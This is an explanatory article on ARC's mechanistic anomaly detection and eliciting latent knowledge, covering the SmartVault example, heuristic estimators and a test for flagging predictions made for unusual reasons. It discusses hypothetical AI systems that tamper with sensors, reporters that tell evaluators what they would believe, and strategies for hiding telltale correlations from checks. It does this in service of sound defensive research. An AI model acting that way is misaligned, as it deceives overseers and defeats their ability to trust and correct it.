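# Defining "the same reason" for a model's output through explanations of its behavior

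## The problem in 2021: a good-looking prediction can have two causes

Mechanistic anomaly detection is a proposed way of supervising a machine-learning model by monitoring how it produces its outputs. A detector would flag an output that looks ordinary but was produced differently from the model's outputs on examples that people already trust. The idea comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on keeping advanced AI systems in line with what people want. It depends on defining when two outputs are produced for the same reason.

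### The diamond in the vault

ARC set out the underlying problem in December 2021 in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). Its example is an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which holds a diamond and has a huge number of sensors and actuators for stopping thieves. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot work all the actuators, so an AI system works them instead. Its core is a predictor, a learned model that takes the camera's footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, another model learns to imitate their judgments, and a search procedure picks actions whose predicted footage scores well. Nobody needs to follow the actions, which may be far too complicated for a person.

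A search like this favors any plan that ends in a picture of a diamond on its pedestal. One such plan locks the thief out. Another lets the thief take the diamond and leaves a convincing fake, or feeds the camera a false image. Faking the picture in either way is sensor tampering, which means making a measurement look good without bringing about the good outcome it is meant to track. Mark Xu, one of the three authors, explained in an interview with Filan (2023) that the diamond stands in for a human being who looks happy, healthy and alive but may not be.

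More cameras help up to a point. Christiano and colleagues favor having many independent sensors but decline to rely on them, partly because a sufficiently sophisticated plan might defeat them all, and partly because they don't want people to have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it. Sending someone to look has the same problem, because that person is one more sensor, and a capable enough system could incapacitate the visitor and write the report itself. In Xu's extreme case, a lone survivor in a box has access to every sensor ever made, but all of them are falsified, so the survivor cannot tell whether anyone else is alive.

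Yet the information is somewhere in the predictor, because its computation has to take tampering into account to predict correctly what a camera will show after someone tampers with it. Christiano and colleagues say that the model "knows" about the tampering in this sense, and they call the task of getting such facts out of it eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. They don't define knowledge formally, but one informal sign they give is a feature of the computation whose reliable correlation with a fact allows the model to predict well.

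The 2021 report is even less precise about "latent". Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that it never specifies for whom the knowledge is latent, and they take it to be whoever is asking the questions. They define a variable as observable for an agent if the agent has immediate access to it when making a decision, and latent otherwise. The diamond's location is latent for people who see only footage. It may also be latent for the model, which would then have to infer it and may be better at doing so than people are.

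### Why checking outputs is not enough

The footage is the same in both cases, so it cannot show which one happened. Christiano and colleagues consider asking the model itself, by adding a second output, a "reporter", that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. People would train the reporter on easy cases, where they are sure of the answer, and hope that it stays honest on hard ones.

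Two different reporters would pass this training. The "direct translator" reads the predictor's internal state and translates it into human terms. The "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from watching the predicted footage. As long as people are right about every training case, both give the same answers and receive the same loss, the error score that training tries to minimize. Their answers differ only when the tampering is good enough to fool people. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* illustrates this with two possible worlds. In one, the diamond is safe. In the other, a thief has it and the hacked camera still shows it in place. The observations are the same in both worlds, so the human simulator gives the same answer.

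Harder training questions narrow the gap but don't close it. Even if skilled operators or people with AI assistants supply the answers, a reporter can simulate the best-informed person whose answers are in the data. It would then be wrong only about tampering that even that person wouldn't understand.

Friedl and colleagues later formalized this worry as a theorem. They consider an evaluator who grades every answer correctly during training but would make mistakes in some situation outside it. If the training method does not discriminate among agents that perform optimally in training, it may produce one that tells the evaluator what the evaluator would believe instead of reporting its own best guess. The theorem shows that this failure is possible but gives no probability for it, and it leaves room for methods that use something besides behavior. Christiano and colleagues had already argued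 informally that many reporters earn a good score and some of them behave badly elsewhere, so choosing among them seems to require information from inside the model.

Their first attempts to use such information penalized the reporter's size and running time. A human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason about the world, whereas a direct translator needs only a mapping from the predictor's concepts to human ones, so a penalty on complexity should favor the direct translator. This works only while the predictor is fairly small, because the mapping can grow with the predictor while the model of a human does not. Past some size, the honest reporter may be the more complex of the two.

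### Reasons for consistency

Other checks compare a reporter's answers across many inputs. In a numerical example from Christiano and colleagues, a thief will take the diamond unless the SmartVault prevents it. In a certain class of situations, the system stops the thief 1% of the time and fakes the footage 1% of the time, so the diamond appears safe in about 2% of cases. Among plans with some harmless-looking feature X, perhaps repeated access to one location in memory, which in fact helps to corrupt the camera, the predictor's probability of tampering is 49%. A person can notice X but doesn't see its significance, so their estimate stays at 1%.

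Given X, the predicted footage shows a diamond about half the time. The human simulator explains that footage as a person would. To a person, a successful defense and tampering seem equally likely, so over many inputs the simulator reports each about 25% of the time. It reports both together only 0.5% of the time, although independent events of that frequency would coincide about 6% of the time. This spurious negative correlation distinguishes it from the direct translator, which reports tampering in 49% of cases, a successful defense in 1%, and both in about 0.5%, as independence predicts.

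A more elaborate bad reporter could hide such correlations by searching the human model for places where they will appear and adjusting its answers to cancel them. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some such cheating strategy always exists, though they call their argument far from conclusive. If they are right, consistent answers do not prove that the reporter is answering honestly.

Eliciting Latent Knowledge therefore asks, in an appendix, why the answers are consistent. People expect an object to stay where it is unless something moves it, and a predictor and reporter together should meet that expectation. With the direct translator, they do so because the predictor already contains structure that keeps diamonds in place, and the translator exposes it. With the human simulator, they do so largely because the reporter searches for a consistent story that fits the observations. Someone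 who could trace the source of the consistency might be able to tell the two reporters apart even when all their answers agree.

The proposal is to treat a reason in a neural network as a way of verifying that the model probably has some property. The crudest way, labeled "just because", is to run the entire computation on many inputs and see that the property holds. A much shorter reason should often be available. Suppose one neuron represents "diamond in the room at 10 minutes", another represents "diamond in the room at 11 minutes", and a large weight connects them. That weight, perhaps with some added facts about the values these neurons typically take, explains why the model predicts that the diamond stays put.

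This was probably the approach that excited them most, but they admitted that it was vague and that they had no good answers to questions like "what are reasons?" Besides verification, they suggested that a reason might be a set of small local relationships that together make up a large one, or that it might have to do with which parts of the model are independent of each other once certain values are fixed. They were also unsure how to use reasons. One could prefer reporters whose consistency has a simple reason, or prefer consistency that rests on facts about the predictor over consistency that the reporter manufactures, but they did not know how to define the second preference. They also gave no rule for deciding when two inputs share a reason, which a detector would need.

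### Trusted data

Within about a year, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had moved almost entirely to this line of work. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes finding out why the model predicts a diamond in cases where a diamond on camera really means a diamond in the vault, then checking whether each new prediction comes about in the same way. This replaces the search for an honest reporter. Much of the appeal is that nobody has to describe tampering in advance or supply examples of it.

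The reference cases are the trusted data, which ARC's researchers also call the clean set or training set. ARC assumes that whenever the diamond appears to remain in the vault on these inputs, it appears that way because it really does remain there. ARC also assumes that the model predicts sensibly on these inputs and, in particular, often predicts that a diamond will be visible.

The 2021 report describes one way to get such data, which is to have a weak AI operate the vault. People can then follow everything it does, and any attempt at tampering is obvious. Xu told Filan that he wanted to assume a clean data set, and invited argument about whether that was reasonable. He also said that if a million samples contain no disaster, then disasters cannot occur at a rate much above one in a million, provided that new inputs come from the same distribution as the old. Even if a data set contains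 no tampering, the model may still give tampering some probability on that data, so the later test allows a small share of bad causes.

### Two explanations of the same prediction

A picture of a diamond is an exact arrangement of millions of pixels. Different cameras give consistent views of the diamond from different angles, and it keeps its place and shape from one frame to the next. Pixels that varied at random would never do this, as Xu remarked to Filan, so the pattern needs an explanation.

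One explanation is that developers trained the model to match reality, and real camera footage has these regularities. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls this the teleological explanation, since it appeals to the purpose of the training. The mechanistic explanation uses only the finished model's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, and the distribution of inputs to explain why the computation produces this pattern of predictions. Training can affect the model's behavior only through the weights, so ARC argues that it should be possible to explain any behavior from the weights and the inputs.

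The proposal needs the mechanistic explanation because the teleological one fits both cases equally well. A hacked camera still shows a diamond, so a model that predicts a diamond on camera is correct, as its developers trained it to be. Someone who knows only the aim of the training cannot tell this prediction from one that rests on a safe diamond. The computations behind the two predictions may well differ, so ARC proposes to examine them.

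A very simple predictor might treat objects, including the diamond, as basic and assume that their properties last. A more complex one might simulate physics in detail and work out, after many steps, that the diamond stays visible on camera because light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms. ARC hopes for a heuristic explanation of how the weights of such a model give rise to lasting objects, meaning an argument that people can check and revise but that is weaker than a proof, which ARC does not expect anyone to find.

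### The general form

ARC also states the problem in general terms. Let *f* be a function that runs the model on an input and returns some property of its output as a number. In the vault example, an input *x* consists of the footage so far and a plan of action, and *f(x)* can be 1 if the model predicts that the diamond will appear safe and 0 otherwise. Let *D* be the trusted data and E[*f*] the average of *f* over *D*. Certain causes make *f* vary around this average on *D*. The problem is to determine, for a new input *x\**, how much of the deviation *f(x\*)* − E[*f*] comes from those same causes and how much comes from something new.

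Suppose the diamond stays in the vault in half of the trusted cases, and the model predicts all of them correctly. Then E[*f*] is 0.5. If the model predicts a diamond in view for a new plan, *f(x\*)* is 1, which is 0.5 above the average. If it predicts this because its computation represents the thief failing and the diamond staying put, the whole 0.5 comes from what drives *f* on *D*. If the computation instead represents a screen with a picture of a diamond in front of the camera, none of the 0.5 comes from that source, even though *f(x\*)* is still 1. In a messy model, where many partial heuristics contribute to one prediction, the share could be anywhere between none and all.

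Ordinary anomaly detection checks whether *x\** looks unusual. In an example Xu gave Filan, a factory sets aside a widget whose measurements lie several standard deviations from the average. Here, whether *x\** is an anomaly depends on how *f* handles it. An innocuous-looking input can be an anomaly if the model processes it in a new way. If the model adds two numbers larger than any in training by the method it has always used, they are not an anomaly.

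## The reference, 2022: a heuristic explanation of behavior on trusted data

A detector that compares a new prediction with the model's usual behavior needs some record of how that behavior comes about. One candidate is a mathematical proof, starting from the model's weights, that its predicted diamonds stay put on the trusted data. The detector would then check whether the proof covers the new input. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, argue that requiring a proof asks for too much, because it has to rule out every correlation or coincidence that could make the claim false, including those nobody has thought of.

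One of their examples has 15 balls on a frictionless pool table. They all start on the left half, each moving at one meter per second in a random direction. How likely is it that most are on the left half 20 seconds later? Describing the table at any moment takes 60 numbers, and the range of possible states soon becomes too messy to track. If the balls are treated as independent, one only has to track the four numbers that describe a single ball, and the answer comes out extremely close to 50%.

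That estimate is sensible, but a proof would have to deal with odd exceptions. If all the balls start far enough apart and moving almost exactly parallel to the dividing line, they never collide and all stay on the left. Over long periods, this rare case accounts for most of the remaining tilt toward the left, and the calculation with independent balls leaves it out. Christiano and colleagues add that the same kind of estimate would fail completely for a physical system that gives rise to complex life, so proving the estimate would first require proving that life is rare in that system. They expect that proofs will typically be impossible for large, interesting systems.

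### The presumption of independence

They propose a weaker object, a heuristic explanation, which they call a heuristic argument. It starts from the presumption of independence, which by default treats two quantities as unrelated until someone points out a relation between them. For two such quantities *X* and *Y*, the best first guess for the average of their product is the product of their averages.

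Mathematicians already reason this way about prime numbers. A random number up to *N* is prime with probability about 1/ln *N*. If "*x* is prime" and "*x* + 2 is prime" were independent, both would hold with probability 1/ln² *N*, so there should be about *N*/ln² *N* pairs of primes two apart, and the count should grow forever. Nobody has proved that it does. The same reasoning wrongly predicts just as many pairs of primes one apart. One of any two neighboring numbers is even, and accounting for this lowers the estimate to zero for all pairs above 2 and 3. For primes two apart, the known corrections together raise the estimate by only about 30%. One of these corrections is that if *x* is odd, so is *x* + 2, which makes *x* + 2 more likely to be prime.

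Christiano and colleagues credit the rule to earlier work, including a 2012 blog post by the mathematician Terence Tao. They aim to turn it into a precise procedure, a heuristic estimator. They compare this with a proof checker, a program that takes a statement and a supposed proof and returns "true", "false" or "don't know". A heuristic estimator takes a formally defined quantity *X* and any number of heuristic arguments π₁, …, πₙ, and returns a best guess, written Ẽ(*X*, π₁, …, πₙ). It always gives a number, even with no arguments. It accepts several arguments because no heuristic argument is conclusive. If Alice finds a reason to think a statement true and Bob finds a reason to think it false, the estimate should reflect both.

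The paper lists six properties that a good estimator should have:

- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- The estimate of a sum is the sum of the estimates, and the same holds for sums with fixed weights.
- For any proof that *X* is at least zero, there is a corresponding argument that keeps the estimate of *X* from going negative, whatever other arguments come with it.
- Irrelevant arguments change nothing.
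- Repeating or reordering arguments changes nothing.
- If no argument relates *X* to *Y*, the estimate of their product is the product of their estimates.

In 2022 the three authors knew of no estimator with all six properties. A follow-up, *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), explores the further requirement that an estimator be unable to predict its own errors.

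They deliberately don't require every valid argument to improve the estimate, though that would be an attractive property. Suppose *A*, *B* and *C* are each either +1 or −1, and nothing more is known about them. The estimate of their sum is 0, and a proof that *A* = 1 raises it to 1. If *B* and *C* both turn out to be −1, the true sum is −1, so a correct argument has moved the estimate further from the truth.

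### A diamond and two sensors

Xu gave Filan a small example in which a camera and a scale both check for a diamond that is there half the time. The version below adds some noise, with rates chosen for illustration. Every quantity in it is either 1 (yes) or 0 (no):

- *D*: the diamond is present, with probability 0.5.
- *N*₁ and *N*₂: noise sets off sensor 1 or sensor 2, each with probability 0.001, independently of each other and of the diamond.
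- *S*₁ = *D* or *N*₁: sensor 1 reports a diamond.
- *S*₂ = *D* or *N*₂: sensor 2 reports a diamond.
- *A* = *S*₁ and *S*₂: both sensors report a diamond.

The behavior to explain is that *A* equals 1 about half the time. The simplest estimator in the 2022 paper, mean propagation, goes through the computation in order, keeping only an average for each quantity and presuming that the factors in each multiplication are independent. Written as arithmetic, *S*₁ is *D* + *N*₁ − *D* × *N*₁, so its average is 0.5 + 0.001 − 0.0005 = 0.5005. *S*₂ has the same average, and *A* is the product of *S*₁ and *S*₂, so the estimated average of *A* is 0.5005², or about 0.2505.

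The true figure is 0.5000005. Both sensors report the diamond whenever it is present, which accounts for 0.5. The other 0.0000005 comes from cases where the diamond is absent and both noises occur. The estimate is about half the true figure because mean propagation treats the sensors as independent in the last step.

Covariance propagation corrects this by carrying covariances through the computation along with the averages. The covariance of two quantities measures how far they rise and fall together, and the average of *S*₁ × *S*₂ equals the product of the two averages plus the covariance. A quantity's covariance with a sum is the sum of its covariances with the parts. To get its covariance with a product, the method multiplies its covariance with each factor by the average of the other factor and adds the results.

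The calculation begins with the variance of *D*, its covariance with itself, which is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The noises have no covariance with *D* or with each other. The remaining steps are:

- Cov(*D*, *D* × *N*₁) = 0.25 × 0.001 = 0.00025
- Cov(*D*, *S*₁) = 0.25 − 0.00025 = 0.24975
- Cov(*S*₁, *D* × *N*₂) = 0.24975 × 0.001 = 0.00024975
- Cov(*S*₁, *S*₂) = 0.24975 − 0.00024975 = 0.24950025

Adding this last covariance to 0.5005² gives 0.5000005, the true value. The covariance, 0.24950025, equals 0.999² × 0.25, where 0.25 is the variance of *D* and each 0.999 is the probability that noise has not already set off one of the sensors, so that its reading depends on the diamond. This term explains the sensors' agreement by tracing it to a particular shared cause. Without the term, the estimate goes back to 0.2505.

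The answer is exact here because the noises are independent. In general, the rule for products requires a guess about how three quantities interact, based only on their pairwise covariances. Christiano and colleagues make this guess by treating the three as jointly Gaussian, that is, as following a multidimensional bell curve. Tracking every pair also takes a lot of computation, since the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of steps. A heuristic argument can therefore be a list of the pairs worth tracking, with every other covariance set to zero. To combine several arguments, one merges their lists. In the diamond example, the list needs only the few pairs that lead from *D* through the sensors.

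Cumulant propagation extends the method to relations among three or more quantities. A cumulant is the part of a joint relation that smaller groups of those quantities don't account for. The cumulant of one quantity is its average, and that of two is their covariance. Suppose three noiseless sensors watch a diamond that is present a tenth of the time, so all three report it with probability 0.1. Multiplying their averages gives 0.001. Adding the contributions of the three covariances brings this to 0.028, and the remaining 0.072 is the third cumulant. Any cumulant that the argument doesn't list counts as zero.

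ARC wants to apply this to neural networks, which are also long sequences of simple arithmetic steps. Xu told Filan that mean propagation is probably quite good for a network with random weights, whose internal quantities have no systematic correlations. It quickly fails in other cases. For example, if a quantity averages zero, mean propagation estimates that its square also averages zero, but the square of any quantity that varies has a positive average.

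### Impossible estimates, and why not maximum entropy

Cumulant propagation has five of the six properties. It does not respect proofs, because it can return a negative estimate for a square. In one example, *X*, *Y* and *Z* each have average 0 and variance 1. *Y* has covariance 0.9 with each of the others, and the covariance of *X* and *Z* is not on the list. Setting that covariance to zero gives (*X* − 2*Y* + *Z*)² an average of −1.2, but the average of a square can't be negative.

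Christiano and colleagues reject replacing negative estimates with zero, because doing so discards the information behind the estimate and breaks the rule for sums. For pairs of quantities, a better fix is to track every covariance, which takes moderately more time. For larger groups, they know of no fix that avoids an exponential slowdown. By mid-2023 ARC had a variant that Xu called reductant propagation, which was more accurate on most of the kinds of circuit its researchers had tried, though he did not claim that it settled the matter.

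Filan asked why ARC didn't use maximum entropy, a standard method that picks the most uncertain probability distribution consistent with the known facts. It does well in the example above, where it sets the missing covariance to 0.81 and the average of the square to a sensible 0.42. Xu said that ARC had considered many versions of it and found them all unsatisfying. For example, a circuit might have two inputs, each equal to 1 half the time, and a gate that computes whether both are 1 but feeds into nothing else. Maximizing uncertainty over everything the circuit computes pushes the gate's probability of being 1 toward 50%, so the method raises the probability of each input to perhaps 60% and makes them slightly correlated.

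Xu objects that a later step in a computation should not change the estimate of an earlier step. In the diamond example, computing *A* should not make the diamond seem more common. Otherwise anyone could distort the estimate of the inputs by adding pointless gates at the end.

He gave Filan another objection, related to what ARC wants to do next. ARC plans to test a new input by dropping parts of an explanation, and the test must allow combinations such as "*S*₁ is on, *S*₂ is on, *A* is off". No true probability distribution permits that combination, because *A* is on whenever both sensors are. In a large circuit, it can also be computationally infeasible to find out which combinations are possible. A usable estimator therefore has to tolerate some inconsistency, but no one has specified how much it can tolerate before its estimates become useless.

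### True facts, badly chosen

Even a well-behaved estimator can go wrong if someone chooses which facts it receives. Xu gave Filan an example that uses a hash function, a fixed rule whose outputs look random. Here it returns +1 or −1 for each whole number, and the goal is to estimate a sum of these outputs, with smaller weights for larger numbers. With no arguments, the estimate is 0. Each argument computes one output and adds it to the estimate. Someone who reports only the +1s can keep raising the estimate without saying anything false.

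More facts don't necessarily improve the estimate. Christiano and colleagues describe infinite sums in which the weights shrink fast enough for the whole sum to be finite, but slowly enough for the positive terms alone to add up to infinity. However many terms the estimator has already received, someone can select further terms that push its estimate as high or as low as they like. Christiano and colleagues therefore ask for more than an argument that gives the right answer in isolation. A well-supported estimate should have some argument that keeps the estimator close to the right value even when someone adds misleading ones.

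Xu first considers having two people search, one for arguments that raise the estimate and one for arguments that lower it. This fails when one kind is easier to find. If the hash function returns −1 three quarters of the time, the person looking for arguments that lower the estimate finds them three times as fast. Filan remarked that the estimate should be below zero in that case anyway, but the paper's appendix has examples in which this approach fails.

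Xu prefers to give the estimator everything the searcher looked at. Suppose the first four outputs are +1, −1, −1 and +1, and the terms have equal weight. If a searcher who wants a high estimate computes all four but reports only the two positive ones, the estimator returns 2. If it receives all four, it returns 0. The searcher cannot know a value before computing it, so if the presumption of independence was right to begin with, each new value is as likely to lower the estimate as to raise it.

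This requires access to the whole search, including anything the searcher already knew. Filan pointed out that the searcher might be an AI system, and that ARC wants explanations partly to find out whether such systems can be trusted. Xu said he wasn't sure how this would work out.

### What counts as explaining

It would be easier to run the two sensors a thousand times and count how often both report a diamond. The answer would be close to 0.5, and it would be more reliable than a heuristic estimate because it doesn't depend on noticing every correlation. Christiano and colleagues still don't regard the count as an explanation, because it is evidence that something makes the sensors agree but doesn't identify the diamond as the cause. One could do the same count even on a circuit that a cryptographer had scrambled beyond recognition. They call this kind of sampling inductive reasoning,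 since it infers a general fact from its consequences, and they want deductive estimators that work forward from the circuit's definition. They admit they cannot state the distinction formally.

The main alternative notion of explanation that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) considered was causal scrubbing, developed by Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. ARC considers it a plausible substitute for heuristic arguments in the same plan and expects the two to run into similar difficulties. Xu told Filan that such approaches, which describe a network in terms of simplified causes and effects, often let researchers measure some quantities by experiment and deduce the rest, whereas ARC wants explanations with "zero empirical parts" that would work for any computation, not only neural networks. He added that if the causal approaches succeeded, ARC would simply call their results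 heuristic arguments.

Ruling out measurement does not rule out every empty explanation. One can prove that a circuit always outputs 1 by checking all of its inputs one after another. Christiano and colleagues accept this as a valid deductive argument but a bad explanation, because each of its many steps seems to work out by coincidence. They suggest counting two kinds of surprise: how unlikely the behavior still seems once the explanation is taken into account, and how much of a coincidence the explanation itself contains. As a crude measure they score an explanation π of a fact φ as

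log Ẽ(φ, π) − |π|,

where Ẽ(φ, π) is the estimated probability of the fact given the explanation, and |π| is the explanation's length. A higher score is better. ARC returned to this idea in 2024 under the name surprise accounting.

Suppose the two sensors agree in 100 trusted cases in a row. If they were unrelated, they would agree about half the time, so the run would have a probability of about 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, or 100 bits of surprise. Listing the 100 agreements removes all of this surprise, but the list has 100 steps, each of them a coincidence, so the explanation is as long as the run it explains. The shared diamond removes nearly all of the surprise, and the description of this one shared cause does not get longer as cases are added. Given *D*, the sensors disagree only when the diamond is absent and noise sets off one of them, which happens in about one case in a thousand, so the whole run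 carries about 0.14 bits of surprise.

This gives a rough answer to how complete an explanation must be. It should keep adding terms as long as each one removes more surprise than it introduces. The formula cannot yet decide close cases, because it treats every step of an argument as equally surprising. The reference calls the exact form unreasonable and leaves open how to measure the surprise in an argument properly.

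Some regularities may also lack a good explanation. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* describes a "no-coincidence principle", which holds that every mathematical expression can be adequately explained by some heuristic argument. The evidence for this principle comes from the history of mathematics. In 1853, for example, Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed that primes divided by 4 leave a remainder of 3 slightly more often than a remainder of 1. Mathematicians eventually found a heuristic explanation, but they still have no proof. Christiano and colleagues believe a significant majority of well-studied patterns now have such explanations, but this is an informal judgment about what mathematicians find convincing.

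Xu described a borderline case to Filan. By Fermat's last theorem, *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2. When *n* is at least 4, a short heuristic argument predicts few or no solutions. When *n* is 3, the short argument predicts infinitely many, and the correct heuristic argument is about as long as the proof. But the short argument also predicts that solutions will be very rare, so their absence becomes surprising only after a long search. That surprise is just enough to justify the long argument. Xu wasn't sure whether this counted for or against ARC's claim.

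### Specific enough to separate two causes

An explanation can be valid and complete but still useless to a detector. For example, "Both sensors went off because something set them off" applies equally well to a real diamond and to tampered sensors. ARC needs explanations specific enough to fit only one of these cases.

The Alignment Research Center gives a test case in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch between alive and dead according to fixed rules. One common pattern, the glider, moves diagonally across the grid. On a grid of 100 by 100 cells, one sensor watches the cell at (25, 25) and a second watches the cell at (75, 75). In the trusted data, whenever the second sensor detects a live cell exactly 200 steps after the first, the cause is a single glider traveling from the first to the second. A model learns to predict the readings of both sensors from the starting grid and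 any gliders that an agent sends in at the edge.

The agent could now send in two gliders, timed so that one hits the near sensor and the other hits the far sensor 200 steps later, and the readings would look the same as before. The explanation that gliders hit the sensors fits both situations. The more specific explanation that the same glider hits both sensors fits the trusted data but excludes the new case. It also explains the regularity better, because it accounts for the delay of exactly 200 steps, which would otherwise be a coincidence.

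The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* gives a simplified version for a neural network. Suppose one neuron represents whether a person is standing in front of a camera, and researchers find that activating it makes the model predict a face on camera and that it tends to be active when one would expect a person to be there. Finding that neuron would be most of the work of explaining why the model predicts faces. If the neuron represents a person and not just the picture of one, it would also distinguish a real person from a tampered camera. ARC doesn't expect to find a single such neuron, but argues that the point holds however complicated the representation is.

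### The cost of finding an explanation

ARC considers finding explanations of the model's behavior the main technical risk in its plan, which also requires a formal definition of explanation and a way to check whether a given output is due to one. The plan needs less than many interpretability researchers aim for, because the explanation only has to be something a computer can find and check, and doesn't have to be short or make sense to a person.

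The Alignment Research Center conjectures that finding an explanation should take no more computation than finding and running the model. The simplest reason to think so would be that explanations are smaller than models. GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. If an explanation of why the words "happy" and "smile" are correlated in its output also takes no more than 175 billion parameters, a random search would find the explanation about as quickly as it would find the model. Training improves a model in small steps, so the argument also requires that whenever the model changes a little, a change of about the same size is enough to update the explanation. The explanation could then develop alongside the model.

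In the Game of Life, an explanation is not always smaller than the model it explains. The rules take about 200 bits to state, but the explanation of some correlation might depend on a particular pattern of 250 cells, which no one could identify just by reading the rules. ARC answers that the pattern creates a noticeable correlation only if it appears often when the game runs from random starting grids. The model must therefore use enough computation for the pattern to appear by chance, and a search of random grids with the same amount of computation should find it too. Such a search should find the glider, which is too complicated to find by adjusting the rules a little at a time.

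This is an argument from a favorable example, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) claimed only that the conjecture looked plausible and that no clear counterexample had turned up. ARC tied the conjecture to a more basic one, that correct labels make it possible to learn efficiently to tell good actions from tampering. If that is false, even perfect labels would not produce a reliable detector, and it would be hard to say that the model "knows" about the tampering. ARC had no strong argument that either conjecture holds in the worst case. Xu told Filan some months later that the hardest part of the plan was to formalize heuristic arguments "in a way that makes them findable". He noted that ordinary proofs meet every other requirement but are too long to find.

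## The test, 2022 to 2023: does the explanation still account for a new input?

Suppose researchers had found a heuristic explanation, π, of why a model predicts a stable diamond on the trusted data. They would still need a way to check whether a new prediction of a diamond happens because of π. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) expected this check to be very difficult but hoped for significant progress on it within six months.

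### Three ways to steal a diamond

Paul Christiano introduces the check informally in the Alignment Research Center's post of November 2022. In his example, π is a short chain of physical facts. The diamond's atoms form a stable arrangement, so they keep reflecting light in the same way. The cameras pick up this light, so the picture doesn't change. A robber can also keep the picture the same, and Christiano describes three ways to do it, each of which breaks π at a different step.

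The robber might swap the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The cameras still record light from a solid object, but no single arrangement of atoms stayed in place. The frames match because the robber studied the diamond and built a fake that reflects light in nearly the same way. If the robber tampers with the cameras instead, π fails at its last step, because the cameras no longer record light from the object.

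An atom-for-atom replica is the hardest case, because the later frame shows exactly the right arrangement of atoms and the cameras record it properly. π fails at its first step. A diamond normally keeps its shape because the forces between its atoms hold them in place against small disturbances. In this heist, an enormous disturbance removed every atom, and the arrangement is the same afterward only because someone deliberately reproduced it.

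Christiano suspects that nobody can steal the diamond and still have it appear on camera for the normal reason. If an action did achieve this, he thinks we could plausibly define it as "not stealing the diamond". He applies similar reasoning to a copied strawberry in the Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life*. The copy's color, seeds and flavor go together because a machine reproduced them, so it doesn't count as a strawberry. Christiano first thought this was a bug but later decided it was right. For example, an AI system asked to move someone across town should not kill them and create a perfect copy at the destination.

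### Why one explanation is not enough

These heists are easy to judge because π is a single chain. In a trained model, a thousand heuristics might contribute to the prediction that a picture stays the same. If the model also gives tampering a small probability on the trusted data, the best explanation of its predictions includes tampering as a minor part. A detector that accepted everything π covers would then accept a hacked camera.

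The Alignment Research Center (ARC) first hoped to use the simplest explanation that captures most of a model's behavior, since that explanation might leave out rare causes. ARC still considers this better than the penalties it had tried on reporters, but doesn't think it always works. Its later approach is to look for any explanation that captures nearly all of the behavior on the trusted data but doesn't capture the new case. If there is one, the new case might be an anomaly.

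### The worst case over sub-explanations

The Alignment Research Center begins with a simplified setting in which a behavior can come about in *n* disjoint ways, with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ on the trusted data. Some of these reasons may be bad, and nobody knows which. But if people prepared the data carefully, they may be confident that all the bad reasons together make up no more than a small share of the behavior, the tolerance ε. A set of reasons *R* is plausibly good if it accounts for the rest:

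Σ *p*ₖ (over all *k* in *R*) ≥ (1 − ε)(*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ)

The score for a new input *x\** is the smallest fraction of the prediction that any plausibly good set accounts for.

Suppose reasons *a*, *b* and *c* produce the behavior in 30%, 19.99% and 0.01% of trusted cases, so it occurs in 50% of them. With ε = 0.001, a plausibly good set must cover at least 49.95% of trusted cases. Reasons *a* and *b* together cover 49.99%, so a set can leave out *c*, but it must include both *a* and *b*. If *a* accounts for 70% of a new prediction and *c* for the other 30%, the score is 0.7.

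Taking the minimum makes the test conservative. If the bad reasons make up no more than ε of the behavior, the complete set of good reasons is one of the plausibly good sets. The score is the smallest value over all these sets, so it can't be higher than the fraction that the good reasons account for. A score of 0.7 therefore means that good reasons account for at least 70% of the prediction, even though nobody has identified them.

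Real explanations do not divide so neatly, but ARC proposes the same procedure for them:

1. Find an explanation π of why the model often predicts, on the trusted data, that the diamond will appear safe.
2. Choose ε above the probability of tampering and other bad reasons on that data.
3. Collect every plausibly good sub-explanation, meaning every one that keeps some of the mechanisms in π, drops the others, and still accounts for at least 1 − ε of the behavior.
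4. For a new input *x\** on which the model predicts a safe-looking diamond, find the least that any of these sub-explanations accounts for.
5. If this is low, flag *x\**. A system that uses the model for planning would choose only among plans that pass.

The test also detects mechanisms that never operate on the trusted data. These mechanisms are not part of π, so no sub-explanation can account for a prediction that depends on them. The choice of sub-explanations needs limits, because someone who could drop any case could always drop the new one.

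Charlie Steiner, commenting under the Alignment Research Center's post, wondered whether the plan needed a second AI to watch the first, and perhaps a third to watch the second. Christiano replied that it didn't, because finding π and finding a sub-explanation that leaves out *x\** are both search problems whose answers a computer can verify, so it matters less who does the searching. (In the same reply he reverses the last step of the test, apparently by mistake, and flags the input when the search finds nothing.) His answer works better for flags than for passes. A flag comes with a particular sub-explanation that anyone can check, but a pass means that no such sub-explanation exists, which an unsuccessful search doesn't prove.

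### The test on the diamond and two sensors

In the running example, *A* means that both sensors report a diamond. This can happen in two disjoint ways. Either the diamond sets off both sensors, with probability 0.5, or both noises occur without a diamond, with probability 0.0000005. The noise mechanism therefore accounts for about one millionth of *P*(*A*). It also represents tampering, since an agent could learn to produce both noises deliberately.

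| Mechanisms kept | Share of *A* on trusted data | Plausibly good at ε = 0.001? | Plausibly good at ε = 0.0000001? | Accounts for *A* when both noises occur without a diamond? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond and noise | 100% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Diamond only | 99.9999% | Yes | No | No |
| Noise only | 0.0001% | No | No | Yes |

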